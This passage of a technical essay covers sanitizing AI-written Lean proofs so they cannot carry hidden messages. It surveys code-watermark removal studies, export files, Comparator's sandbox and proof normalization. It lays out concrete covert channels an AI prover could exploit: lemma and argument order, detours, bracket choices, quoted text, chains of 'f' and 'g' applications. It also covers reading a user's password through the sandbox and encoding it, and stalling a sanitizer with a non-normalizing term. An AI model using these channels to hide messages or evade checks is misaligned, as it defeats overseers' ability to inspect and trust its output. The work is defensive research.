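### What the remaining 180 bits consist of

The specimen proof still has 100 choices between tactics, 50 optional detours and 30 choices between library lemmas. Together they could encode 22 characters of ordinary text.

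Real proofs give the AI more choices of this kind, such as which intermediate facts to state as separate lemmas rather than prove on the spot, and the order in which a lemma takes its arguments. A helper lemma with five independent hypotheses can list them in 120 orders, so the choice of order can carry 6.9 bits, and renaming the hypotheses does not change their order. A sanitizer could sort the arguments too, but it would have to rewrite every use of the lemma to match.

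### How marks in program code survive the same treatment

No published experiment appears to test these steps on formal proofs. The closest research is on watermarks that companies want to put in AI-written code. Researchers test whether a watermark survives when a user edits the code to remove it without breaking the program. A sanitizer would similarly try to remove a hidden message from a proof while keeping the proof valid.

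The experiments on code apply to proofs only by analogy, because a rewritten proof has to satisfy the kernel rather than pass a set of tests. They also test particular watermarks, so removing one shows only that one encoding failed.

Removing comments and other natural language makes some watermarks much harder to detect. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) removed the comments and surrounding explanations from AI answers to 164 Python problems. Detection fell from 87.20% to 16.46% for the SWEET watermark and from 87.19% to 20.73% for EWD. These watermarks nudge the model's choice of each next token, and a model has more freedom in prose than in code. Lin and colleagues designed their own watermark to be in the code itself, but its detection rate still fell from 85.37% to 34.76%.

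Reformatting and renaming achieve much less against a watermark hidden in two places. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks Python code both in the variable names, for example by adding an underscore at the end, and in the choice between equivalent constructions, such as a loop and its one-line form. Either mark is enough for detection. The method still detected 97–100% of the marked programs after a standard formatter had rewritten the layout, and 96–98.67% after random renaming. Renaming reduced detection to 72% for a rival scheme and to 20.98% for SWEET, though SWEET had detected only 32–41% of these programs before any changes.

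Nie and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which constructions carry the mark. They concede that an attacker who knew could easily strip the mark by rewriting all of them. A sanitizer that prints every loop in the same form has the same effect, provided its standard form covers the constructions the sender uses.

Several experiments rename only some of the variables, which is much weaker than renaming them all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, renamed half of them and still got an AUROC of about 0.90. The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a marked program above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) reports more than 0.93 for another watermark, also with half the variables renamed, but that watermark did worse than *RoCoMark*'s when Zhang,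 Li and colleagues tested both.

Renaming every variable does not remove a message hidden elsewhere. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) encodes a message in how a project's source files are arranged in folders. The message lost no bits in 216 trials, some of which renamed all the local variables. A proof with millions of lines also consists of many files, so a sanitizer has to arrange the files itself. The simplest way is to put all the helper lemmas into one sorted file.

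Heavier rewriting removes more of a hidden message, but often not all of it. In the *RoCoMark* experiments, five language models rewrote programs that each carried a four-bit message, and the receiver still read 75.3% of the bits correctly. If the errors are independent, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of about 0.19 bits for each bit sent, so the four-bit message can convey about 0.8 bits of information. In one example, the rewriting model changed all the variable names and how the program computed a sum, but it kept the `while` loop that the watermark had introduced, and all four bits survived.

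The most complete removal comes from obfuscators, programs that make code hard to read without changing what it does. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four obfuscators against three code watermarks. The watermarks are of a common type in which each token depends on the few before it, so a detector needs short runs of tokens to survive intact, and renaming and restructuring break up those runs. In each of the two programming languages tested, at least one obfuscator pushed all detection scores below 0.6.

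Their theory explains this by modeling an obfuscator as a long random walk through equivalent programs, in which every change is reversible. After enough steps, the end point depends only on which programs the walk can reach, not on where it began, so a message in the choice of starting program is lost. To extend this to all programs, they must assume that the watermark signal is unrelated to which group of reachable programs the code belongs to. This held in 96.11% of the 1,620 groups they tested, but a hostile sender could deliberately violate the assumption by hiding the message in a feature that the obfuscator never changes.

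### Gaps that a text-level sanitizer can leave

*Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell who wrote a piece of code, comes closest to the whole sequence of steps. It deletes comments, documentation strings and type annotations from Python programs, renames local variables to v0, v1 and so on, and prints the programs again from their syntax trees. The tool that does this needed two fixes because the first version missed some names, including those of functions defined inside other functions, and the second broke some imports.

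If a proof sanitizer breaks an import, the proof fails as soon as Lean runs it, but if it overlooks a name, the proof remains valid with the AI's own word still in it, and Lean reports no error. Users can test for such oversights by randomly scrambling a proof's names, layout and lemma order, then sanitizing both the original and the scrambled copy. If the outputs differ, the sanitizer's output still depends on at least one of those choices.

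*Style, Not Self* stripped only comments and documentation strings from the four of its 3,084 programs that could not be parsed. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a hostile sender would deliberately write files that fail to parse to get the lighter treatment. A proof sanitizer should refuse any file it can't process completely.

The researchers also left quoted text alone, so error messages survived. Quoted text can appear in a Lean proof as well:

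```lean
have note : "any text at all" = "any text at all" := rfl
```

This line states that a piece of text equals itself, which `rfl` proves. Renaming changes `note` to something like `v7` but keeps the text. A sender can also use a large number in place of the text, or raise the limit on how long Lean may work on a proof. Any high enough limit will do, so its digits can carry a message. The sanitizer should set all such limits itself and reject quoted text that the theorem's statement does not need.

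A Lean file can also define custom notation, meaning new symbols and grammar that later lines can use. The AI can choose these symbols freely, and a renaming tool misses them because they are not variables or lemmas. The parser can't read the later lines until Lean has processed the definitions. This is probably why the mathematician Patrick Massot, in the 2021 thread of the Zulip Chat Archive, saw "no hope" of writing a Lean 4 formatter in any language other than Lean. The easiest rule is to allow only notation from the trusted library.

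Renaming a lemma can break a valid proof if code in the file refers to the lemma by its name as text. A Lean file can contain small programs that construct proofs, and such a program may build the name `step_3` from the word "step" and a number, then look it up. If the sanitizer has renamed that lemma, the lookup fails.

Sorting can break a proof even when no lemma refers to another. The tactic `simp` simplifies a claim using every lemma that carries a certain tag, so a tagged helper lemma affects each later use of `simp`, even in proofs that never mention it. If the sanitizer moves the lemma below one of those proofs, that proof may fail. The sanitizer can keep tagged lemmas in place, but then the AI still controls part of the ordering. Alternatively, it can sort after elaboration has turned each use of `simp` into explicit steps.

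## Translating the proof into the low-level term that the kernel checks

A sanitizer can avoid several problems with editing proof scripts by working on the proof term. When Lean builds the term, it expands any custom notation, finds every lemma the file refers to by name, and turns each use of `simp` into explicit steps. Elaboration, the translation from script to term, also removes some of the AI's choices by itself, because many scripts produce the same term.

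### From script to term

*LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for searching for Lean proofs, describes an unfinished proof as a term with holes. The word `by` creates a single hole, which stands for a proof of the whole claim. Each tactic fills a hole, sometimes with a partial term that has new holes, and the proof is complete when no holes remain. The table shows this for the theorem `a ∧ b ∧ a`.

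| Command | Term so far |
|---|---|
| `by` | `?1` |
| `apply And.intro` | `And.intro ?2 ?3` |
| `exact ha` | `And.intro ha ?3` |
| `apply And.intro` | `And.intro ha (And.intro ?4 ?5)` |
| `exact hb` | `And.intro ha (And.intro hb ?5)` |
| `exact ha` | `And.intro ha (And.intro hb ha)` |

Lean then puts `fun a b ha hb =>` in front of the term, using the names in the theorem's statement. A script that proves the right half of the claim before the left half fills the same holes in a different order and produces the same term.

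### The export file

Lean saves the term in a compiled file along with other information, such as documentation strings. The official tool lean4export then writes the term to an export file, in a simple format that other programs can read. *Export format*, a page in an online guide to checking Lean proofs, explains that anyone can check such a file with software entirely separate from Lean.

An export file gives a number to each name and each expression, and later lines refer to earlier ones by number. Lean's documentation of an older version of the tool includes an example for the expression `let x : Nat := Nat.zero; x`, which gives zero the name `x` and then returns `x`. Three of its seven lines are:

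```text
1 #NS 0 x
2 #EV 0
3 #EZ 1 0 1 2
```

The first line assigns the number 1 to the name `x`. The second defines expression 2 as a reference to the nearest bound variable, using a de Bruijn index. The third builds the whole `let` expression from name 1, the type, the value and expression 2. The file includes the name, but a checker doesn't need it because the reference uses a number. If the AI replaced `x` with a sentence, the proof would still pass.

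The names of universe levels stay in the file too. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes such as the one caused by a type that contains all types. A lemma that works at any level has a name for that level, usually `u`, but the author can choose another.

The file also records what kind of brackets the author put around each argument. Lean has four kinds, which determine whether a user of the lemma must supply the argument or Lean infers it. The kernel ignores the difference, so each argument can carry up to two bits of a hidden message.

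Lean can also attach metadata to parts of a term, as notes for its own tools that don't affect the check. Velleman (2022), in *Expr.mdata*, found that `have`, the command that states an intermediate result, had wrapped a claim in a note called `noImplicitLambda` without changing the claim itself. A program in the AI's file could attach notes that contain a message. According to the documentation of WuProver's *lean4export*, a copy of the official tool, the exporter removes metadata by default, and the option `--export-mdata` keeps it. A sanitizer should leave that option off.

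The next table shows what happens to each kind of choice if the sanitizer exports a file with these default settings.

| Choice in the script | In the export file |
|---|---|
| Comments, documentation strings, layout | Gone |
| Notation, such as `->` or `→` | Gone |
| Tactics that build the same term | Gone |
| Order in which tactics fill the holes | Gone |
| Metadata | Gone |
| Order of intermediate results | Stays |
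| Cited library lemmas | Stay |
| Detours | Stay |
| Helper lemmas and their names | Stay |
| Names of variables and universe levels | Stay |
| Quoted text and numbers | Stay |

The term keeps the order of intermediate results because each `have` contains the rest of the proof. If a proof states ten intermediate results that don't depend on each other, their order can carry log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits. The wording of each result can also carry bits. Lean can verify by computation that `n + 0 = n` and `n = n` are the same claim, but the term keeps whichever one the author wrote.

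### The specimen after elaboration

The invented specimen had 180 bits left after renaming and sorting. Elaboration removes the 100 bits in the choice of tactics, because each choice is between two commands that produce the same term. The 50 optional detours and 30 choices between library lemmas remain, at one bit each, so the specimen can still carry 80 bits, or ten characters of ordinary text.

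Elaboration alone would leave many more bits. If the sanitizer exported the AI's original file without editing it, elaboration would remove the 8,184 bits in the comments, layout and tactic choices. Up to 749 bits would remain, 640 of them in names.

### When two tactics build different terms

The saving of 100 bits depends on an assumption that often fails in real proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a small example in which the author has a proof `h` of `a = b` and wants to prove `b = a`. The command `exact h.symm` does this by citing the symmetry of equality. Another command, `rw [h]`, works just as well by replacing `a` with `b` in the claim, which leaves `b = b`. The two terms are, in outline:

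```lean
Eq.symm h
Eq.mpr (id (congrArg (fun _a => b = _a) h)) (Eq.refl b)
```

A receiver can easily tell these apart, so the choice between the two commands still carries one bit. If 60 of the specimen's 100 tactic choices were like this one, elaboration would leave 140 bits instead of 80.

The second term also contains the name `_a`, which the tactic generated and which is not in the script. A sanitizer that has already renamed everything in the script therefore has to rename the variables again in the term. Otherwise, two tactics whose terms differ only in such names would still produce different files.

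Elaboration sometimes removes more than it does in the specimen. An author can give `simp` a list of lemmas to try, and adding a useless lemma normally doesn't change the term, so elaboration would remove a message hidden in the choice of useless lemmas.

No one seems to have measured how often a change of tactic changes the term. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) comes closest, comparing 19 Lean proofs of three theorems. Some were differently written versions of the same argument, and no two of these had the same term after all detours were removed. Their terms must also have differed before that, since identical terms would have stayed identical. But the versions differed by more than a single tactic, so the result shows only that rewriting an argument usually changes the term.

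Nikolaou also built a small proof system and used it to write three versions of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. One was direct, another proved a lemma first, and the third spelled out one step in more detail. A mathematician would call all three the same proof, but their terms had 74, 94 and 119 parts.

### Elaboration runs the AI's code

Deleting comments is safe because the sanitizer only has to read the file. Elaboration is riskier because it runs any code in the file. Lean's reference manual warns that this code can do anything on the user's computer, and that no check can be trusted once it has compromised the system.

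In *A better Lean checker*, a thread on Lean's user forum, Rute (2025) points out that code can run as soon as someone opens a Lean file, so opening the AI's file in an editor just to look at it is already risky. Niels Voss, another participant, described how a file could install a virus that changes Lean itself so that it accepts certain proofs from then on. The virus could be disguised as a repair to the Lean installation.

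For the most extreme cases, Voss suggested using two computers, an untrusted one to run the tactics and a trusted one to check the result. A sanitizer could do the same by accepting only export files, which leaves the elaboration to whoever runs the AI. An export file is data, so the user's computer reads it without running anything in it. The AI could then write a term that no tactic would build, but the sanitizer has to handle strange terms anyway, since a program inside a Lean file can build them too.

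### How Comparator checks a hostile proof

The official answer to this danger is the sandboxed check in Lean's *Comparator*. The user's trusted file, called the challenge file, states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. The full procedure has five steps:

1. It builds the challenge file inside a sandbox and exports the result.
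2. It does the same with the solution file. The sandbox lets the AI's code write to the project's build folder and to the system's device files, but nowhere else.
3. It compares the two exports. The theorem must be the same in both, and so must every definition that the theorem relies on.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list, which normally contains Lean's three standard ones.
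5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel. The user can also have nanoda, an independent kernel, check it.

The comparison in step 3 catches tricks that are hard to see in the text. In Rute's example, a file redefines `+` on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The file passes an ordinary build and several other checks, and Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. But the exported theorem refers to a different operation from the one in the user's challenge file, so the two theorems don't match.

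Comparator works with export files because Lean's compiled files are dangerous to load. Lean loads a compiled file straight into memory and follows the addresses it finds there, so an attacker could craft a file that takes over the program reading it. A program has to parse an export file before it can use the contents.

A second kernel protects against bugs in the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a kernel written in Lean itself, the first complete alternative to the official one for Lean 4. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20–50% longer than the official kernel. Flaws still turn up in Lean and its checkers, including one that Trail of Bits reported in September 2026 and Lean's developers fixed within five days.

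Chris Bailey, who also took part in Rute's thread, noted that replaying all of a large project through the kernel takes a lot of time and computing power. He thought full replay was suitable for high-profile results but not for a training loop, where an AI produces proofs constantly.

### From a checked proof to a sanitized one

The non-profit behind Lean developed Comparator for the AIMO contests, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. Its purpose is to judge whether a proof is correct, so its result is acceptance or rejection. A proof with a threat in every variable name would pass. The export files are only a means to that result, but they are a good starting point for a sanitizer, which needs to do several more things:

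- **Build in isolation.** The computer that elaborates the proof should hold only Lean, the trusted library and the AI's file.
- **Export selectively.** lean4export can write out one chosen theorem and whatever it depends on, which leaves out any lemma that the AI added but never used.
- **Standardize the term.** The sanitizer applies the same rules for names, lemma order and quoted text as in a script. It also renames universe levels and uses one kind of bracket throughout the helper lemmas.
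- **Write a new file.** It discards the original export file and numbers the entries in the new one by a fixed rule.
- **Check again.** It runs the kernel on the new file and compares the theorem with the user's statement once more.
- **Release nothing else.** The compiled files may still contain the AI's comments, and the AI's code can print any text it likes to the build log.

Isolation matters because Comparator's sandbox lets the AI's code read the whole file system. The risk is small when the only output is a verdict, but larger when the user publishes the proof. The code could read a password on the user's computer and encode it in the proof by including or omitting detours. The published proof would then leak information that the AI never had. The formula for residual capacity doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the output depends only on the proof the AI submits. A user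 can test for such leaks by building the same file on two computers with different contents and comparing the terms.

The export file needs replacing because the AI might control how it is written. *Export format* notes that users don't need to trust the exporter, since the checker examines the result anyway. This is true for correctness, but a sanitizer must also remove hidden messages. If a crafted compiled file took over the exporter, the exporter could write a valid proof that the kernel would accept and hide a message in the numbering of its entries.

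With these additions, the specimen's 80 bits are all in the term's detours and its choice of library lemmas. But people find a term much harder to read than a script.

### Programming style that survives compilation

An author's style might survive elaboration even when the author isn't trying to send a message. Nobody seems to have tested this on formal proofs, but researchers have studied a similar process, compilation, which translates a program's source code into machine code and normally removes comments, layout and the names of local variables.

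Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried to identify programmers from compiled files alone in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015, revised for a conference in 2018). They used nine programs from each of 100 entrants in Google's programming contest. A classifier trained on eight of each person's programs identified who wrote the ninth 96% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. With 600 programmers, its accuracy was 83%.

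They then compiled the programs at the highest level of optimization, which restructures code to run faster, and accuracy fell only to 89%. It fell to 72% when they left the programs unoptimized but removed the compiled files' tables of symbols, such as function names.

A replication by Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, suggests that these figures are too high. They used the original software on a similar set of programs from the same contest. They ran the harder tests with only 20 programmers, which should have made those tests easier.

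| Test | Caliskan and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized, 100 programmers | 96% | 63% |
| Unoptimized, 20 programmers | 99% | 82% |
| Optimized | 89–93% (100 programmers) | 79–81% (20 programmers) |
| Symbols stripped | 72% (100 programmers) | 58% (20 programmers) |

Ali and colleagues also looked at which features the classifier relied on. One of the tools had treated the entire file as machine code, including the parts that hold text and other data. Of the 33 most important features from this tool, 29 came from such misread data. Six of those came from the names of the source files, which the compiler had copied into the compiled file. These names contained the programmer's username, which in effect gave the classifier the answer.

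When Ali and colleagues limited this tool to the actual machine code, accuracy with 20 programmers fell from 82% to 68%, and to 54–57% for optimized programs. These accuracies are far above the 5% expected from guessing, although another tool could still see the names of some functions.

The Lean kernel doesn't need variable names to check a proof, but they still end up in the exported file, just as a source file's name ends up in a compiled program even though the compiler doesn't need it. A sanitizer's designer therefore has to check what the exported file contains, because the exporter may include information that the checker ignores.

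More recently, in *GoCoMA*, Choudhury, Maurya and colleagues (2026) studied AI authors, using 32,000 C programs that eight language models had written for the same 4,000 tasks. They compiled each program, turned the bytes of the compiled file into an image, and trained image classifiers to identify which model wrote each program. The best classifier was right 71.5% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. A classifier that read the source code reached 94%, so compilation hid part of the signal but not most of it. They don't report stripping the symbols, so some of the remaining signal may have been in function names.

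Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit, based on these accuracies, on how much information a file must contain about its author. For the replication with 100 programmers, the limit is about 3.2 bits per program out of a possible 6.6. For the eight language models, it is about 1.3 bits out of a possible 3.

It is unclear whether a proof term would reveal more or less about its author than a compiled program. Lean's elaborator doesn't optimize the proof, so the author's structure should survive better. But automated tactics generate large parts of many terms, and those parts reflect how the tactic works more than how the author writes. If enough style survives, a model could recognize proofs written by copies of itself and use that to choose which files to search for a message.

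## Normalizing the proof term

After elaboration, the specimen's proof term can still carry 80 bits, 50 of them in optional detours and 30 in choices between library lemmas. A sanitizer can remove the detours by normalizing the term, which means applying a few fixed rewriting rules until none applies.

### The rewriting rules

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-reduction | `(fun h => And.intro h h) ha` | `And.intro ha ha` |
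| Eta-expansion | `f`, a proof of `a → b` | `fun h => f h` |
| Unfolding | `helper ha` | `(fun h => And.intro h h) ha` |

Beta-reduction applies a function to its argument by replacing the function's variable with that argument. Eta-expansion writes out a variable that the author omitted, so `f` and `fun h => f h` end up the same. Unfolding replaces the name of a helper lemma or definition with its content, here `fun h => And.intro h h`. The result can usually be beta-reduced again, which turns `(fun h => And.intro h h) ha` into `And.intro ha ha`.

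A rule for pairs works like beta-reduction. It turns `And.left (And.intro ha hb)`, the detour in the little theorem, into `ha`.

The sanitizer should use eta to add variables, never to remove them. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) discusses the term `fun x : A => (fun y : B => y) x`. Beta-reduction turns it into `fun x : A => x`, but removing `x` with eta gives `fun y : B => y`. In a valid Lean proof, A and B must be the same claim by Lean's rules, but the author may have written one as `n + 0 = n` and the other as `n = n`, so the sanitizer also has to normalize the claims written inside the term.

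For simple logics, normalization always finishes. *A Modular Lean 4 Framework for Confluence and Strong Normalization* (2025) gives machine-checked proofs of this for terms built from functions, pairs and case distinctions, which correspond to "implies", "and" and "or". *New Proofs of Weak Normalization for Propositional Logic* (2026) includes a normalization function that runs in Lean and stops on every input. Lean's own logic is much richer and has no such guarantee.

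### Removing intermediate results

Normalization also removes intermediate results. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a small example that proves `a ≤ c + 1` from `hab : a ≤ b` and `hbc : b ≤ c`. With its hypotheses renamed, it reads:

```lean
have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

The proof term is in effect `(fun hac => Nat.le_succ_of_le hac) (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)`, a function applied to a known argument. Beta-reduction removes the claim `hac` and gives `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)`.

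Logicians call an intermediate claim like `hac` a cut, and they call removing all such claims cut elimination. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that every proof in standard systems of logic has a cut-free version.

Normalizing the proof term removes several ways for the AI to hide a message. The order of independent intermediate results no longer matters, because every order gives the same normalized term. It also doesn't matter whether the AI put a fact in a helper lemma, stated it with `have` or proved it on the spot. The sanitizer unfolds all the helper lemmas, so it doesn't need to standardize their names or order.

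Normalization removes any intermediate result that the proof never uses. In the earlier example, it removes the line stating that a piece of text equals itself, along with the text.

### The specimen after normalization

The specimen's 50 detours are all like the one in the little theorem, so normalization removes their 50 bits. The 30 choices between library lemmas remain, because the sanitizer unfolds only the AI's own lemmas and keeps the names of trusted library lemmas. The specimen can still carry 30 bits, or nearly four characters of ordinary text.

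Unfolding the library lemmas too would merge two of them only if their proofs had the same normal form. This might happen when one lemma is an alias for the other, but most pairs of lemmas have different proofs.

The total also depends on how many tactic choices are assumed to produce different terms. If 60 of the specimen's 100 choices did, as with `h.symm` and `rw [h]`, 90 bits would remain. The terms from those two apply different library lemmas to the same hypothesis, and none of the rules above turns one into the other.

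### A normal proof for every binary string

Normalization can also leave a proof with unlimited room for a message. Consider this theorem, which holds for any proposition A:

```lean
theorem loops (A : Prop) : (A → A) → (A → A) → A → A
```

A proof takes a proof `x` of A and two functions, `f` and `g`, which each turn a proof of A into a proof of A. It has to return a proof of A. The obvious choice is `x`, but `f x` and `g (f x)` are also proofs of A.

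In fact, a normal proof can apply any finite sequence of `f` and `g` to `x`. After the opening `fun f g x =>`, what follows must be a proof of A. Since nothing is known about A, this can only be `x` itself, or `f` or `g` applied to another proof of A. The same options apply to that inner proof, and so on until `x` ends the sequence. If `f` stands for 0 and `g` for 1, each normal proof corresponds to exactly one binary string:

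| Normal proof | String |
|---|---|
| `fun f g x => x` | empty |
| `fun f g x => f x` | 0 |
| `fun f g x => g x` | 1 |
| `fun f g x => f (g (g x))` | 011 |

There are 2^n strings of length n, so a normal proof with n applications can carry n bits. For example, 800 applications can carry 100 characters of text. The match is exact for proofs that use only functions and the three inputs. Lean also allows proofs that cite library lemmas, and these can only increase the capacity.

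None of these proofs contains a detour, because beta-reduction needs a function whose body is known, and `f` and `g` are variables. Eta-expansion helps only a little. It turns the proof `fun f g => f` into `fun f g x => f x`, so the string 0 has one normal proof instead of two.

The rules can't merge these proofs because they also apply to ordinary programs and must not change a program's result. Suppose A is the type of natural numbers, `f` doubles a number, `g` adds one and `x` is 3. Then `f (g x)` is 8 and `g (f x)` is 7. When A is a proposition, a reader who only wants to know whether it holds can ignore the difference between the two terms.

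The shortest proof returns `x`. A sanitizer that always released the shortest proof would leave no choice of proof here, but finding the shortest proof of a theorem is a different task from removing detours.

An AI can create the same situation as in this theorem in any proof that uses an equation. Suppose `h` is a hypothesis that `a = b`. Then `Eq.symm (Eq.symm h)`, which swaps the two sides twice, is also a proof of `a = b`. So is `Eq.trans rfl h`, which combines `a = a` with `a = b`. The AI can use these two operations as `f` and `g`, and wrap `h` in any sequence of them before using it.

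Unfolding the two library lemmas doesn't help, because both reduce only when `h` is a concrete proof, and here `h` is a hypothesis. A sanitizer could add rules to delete these two patterns, but an AI could look for other loops in a library as large as Mathlib. The specimen's 30 bits come only from the choices listed in its table, so an AI that also used loops like these would have more bits.

### Proof irrelevance

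Lean's kernel already treats all of these proofs as equal. Under the rule of proof irrelevance, any two proofs of the same proposition count as the same, and Lean accepts this without further argument, as a one-line theorem in the Zulip Chat Archive shows:

```lean
theorem proof_irrel {a : Prop} (h₁ h₂ : a) : h₁ = h₂ := rfl
```

The rule makes it easier to work with objects that contain proofs. For example, a user can define an even number as a number together with a proof that it is even. As *Foundations* (2020) explains, two such objects are equal whenever their numbers are equal, however the user proved those numbers even.

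*Controlling unfolding in type theory* (2022) describes a normalization algorithm as a one-to-one match between classes of equal terms and normal forms. If all proofs of a theorem are equal, they form a single class and should, in theory, have a single normal form. A sanitizer that output this form would pass on zero bits of any hidden message.

The rule lets the kernel accept two given proofs as equal without comparing them, but it doesn't determine which one to print. Coquand's *Reduction Free Normalization for a proof-irrelevant type of propositions* (2021) proves that normalization works for a type theory very close to Lean's, and its normal forms contain the constant 0 in place of a proof. Every proof of the theorem above becomes, in outline, `fun f g x => 0`.

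This form can't carry a message, but it isn't a proof either. The 0 may only replace a proof that exists, but a reader who receives the 0 can't check that one did and must trust whoever put it there. The reader gets little more than a claim that the theorem is true.

A sanitizer that releases a checkable proof therefore has to ignore proof irrelevance and use a stricter notion of equality, based on beta, eta and unfolding. Proof irrelevance is still useful because it allows a sanitizer to replace one proof with any other proof of the same proposition, and later definitions and theorems that mention the first proof will in principle still be valid.

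### How long a normalized proof can get

Removing an intermediate result shortens a proof that uses the result only once, because the proof no longer has to state it separately. If the proof uses the result many times, the normalized term contains a copy of the result's proof at each use. For example, if each of 20 intermediate results uses the previous one twice, the full expansion contains 2^20, or about a million, copies of the first.

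In the worst case, proofs grow far more than this. Around 1980, the logicians Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each found a series of first-order theorems whose proofs become enormous without cuts. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) describes Statman's series, in which the i-th theorem has a proof with cuts whose size is polynomial in i, but no elementary function of i bounds the size of the smallest cut-free proof. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) uses Orevkov's result in the same way.

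An elementary function is one that stays below some fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^i, 2^(2^i) or 2^(2^(2^i)). So however tall a tower we choose, some theorem in the series has no cut-free proof smaller than that tower. The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete example in his 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*. According to Aryal, the example's proof takes a few pages with lemmas but wouldn't fit in the physical universe without them.

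The proof can grow by more than a single exponential only if an intermediate result is an implication. The proof of an implication is a function. When the sanitizer copies this function to a place where the proof applies it to an argument, it creates a new detour, and removing that detour can create more.

Aryal measured how often such problems occur. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared their proof terms with those in Mathlib. The table covers proofs of at least ten steps.

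| | Mathlib | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 25,928 |
| Proofs with at least one intermediate result | 17% | 47% |
| Intermediate results used exactly once | 74% | 82% |
| Intermediate results used more than once | 25% | 16% |
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate results than without | 13% | 40% |

Removing intermediate results would shorten 40% of the AI-written proofs. New detours appeared in only 1.9% of the AI-written proofs and 0.8% of Mathlib's. But some Mathlib proofs with hundreds of nested intermediate results would become 2^300 to 2^450 times longer, too long for any computer to write out.

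Unfolding helper lemmas typically increases size more. When Aryal replaced each citation of a project's own lemmas with the cited lemma's proof, the median project grew about 2.1 times in Mathlib and 2.8 times in OpenAI's library.

### Keeping repeated parts shared

The sanitizer can avoid most of this growth by storing each distinct part of the term once and referring to it wherever it recurs, as the export format already does. Aryal used the same technique, called hash-consing, to calculate the size of cut-free proofs without writing them out. For a proof that a certain 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1, the full cut-free term has 561,653 parts, but only 8,156 of them are distinct.

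Aryal limited each proof to 200,000 distinct parts, and only 10 of 254,147 Mathlib proofs exceeded the limit. A full normalizer would do somewhat worse, because this calculation did not remove the new detours that appear during normalization. Sharing saves at most a single exponential, so it makes little difference to the towers of exponentials in the Statman and Orevkov results.

The sanitizer, not the AI, must determine which parts of the proof term are shared, and it can do this by storing every distinct part exactly once. If it instead kept the AI's intermediate results wherever they save space, the AI could still choose which repeated parts to name.

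A sanitizer can also put intermediate results back by a fixed rule to make the proof easier to read. Aryal's test for whether a result saves space would be a good basis for one. If a proof uses a part of size s in u places, naming it saves space when

(u − 1) · s > u + 1.

For example, a part of size 10 that occurs three times is worth naming, since 20 is greater than 4. A part of size 3 that occurs twice is not, since both sides equal 3. The rule must depend only on the normalized term, so that the AI's original layout does not affect the outcome. The new names and claims may not be the ones a mathematician would choose.

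### Proofs that never finish normalizing

Some valid Lean proofs have no normal form. Abel and Coquand (2020), in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, construct one using two features of Lean's logic. The logic is impredicative, so a proposition can quantify over all propositions, including itself. It also has a function `cast`, which converts a proof of A into a proof of B, given a proof that A and B are equal. When A and B are already the same proposition, `cast` returns the original proof without evaluating the proof that they are equal.

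Their main example for Lean also uses an axiom called propositional extensionality, one of the three that Lean users normally accept. It makes logically equivalent propositions equal, so any two true propositions are equal. Let T be the true proposition "for every proposition A, A implies A". The example has two parts:

- `delta` is a proof that T implies T. It takes a proof `z` of T, applies it to the proposition `T → T` and the obvious proof `id` of that proposition, and then applies the result to `z` again.
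- `omega` is a proof of T. Given a proposition A and a proof of A, it could simply return that proof. Instead it uses `cast` to convert `delta` into a proof of A, which is allowed because `T → T` and A are both true and therefore equal.

Applying `delta` to `omega` gives a valid proof of T. But normalizing it leads back to the start:

```text
delta omega
omega (T → T) id omega
(cast ... delta) omega
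delta omega
```

In the third line, `cast` converts a proof of `T → T` into a proof of `T → T`, so it returns `delta` unchanged.

This refutes Benjamin Werner's 2008 conjecture that every term in his type theory with proof irrelevance has a normal form. It doesn't show that the theory is inconsistent, so it gives no way to prove a false theorem. Abel and Coquand also say that the result doesn't affect canonicity, the property that every closed term for a natural number computes to an actual number. They left open whether normalization holds in a predicative theory.

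Abel and Coquand ran the example in Lean 3.4.2, where the `#reduce` command, which normalizes a term, never finished. Current Lean still has the problem, and Carneiro and colleagues describe its type theory as known to be non-normalizing. Coquand's positive result is consistent with this because the system he studied has no equality type with such a `cast`, and his normal forms also replace proofs with 0.

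*Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible* (Felicissimo, Leray et al., 2026) discusses another source of endless computation. Lean lets a user define a recursive function by proving that the recursion stops. If that proof relies on a false assumption, unfolding the function can go on forever. Lean therefore limits the number of computation steps, and it now hides such termination proofs from unfolding by default. Rocq and Agda avoid both problems by restricting how proofs in their proof-irrelevant universes can influence computation.

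Ordinary use of the kernel is mostly unaffected, because the kernel can check each step of `delta omega` without normalizing the whole proof, and proof irrelevance means it doesn't have to compare proofs in detail. But an AI could make a sanitizer that normalizes proofs run forever by including `delta omega` in a proof that the kernel accepts.

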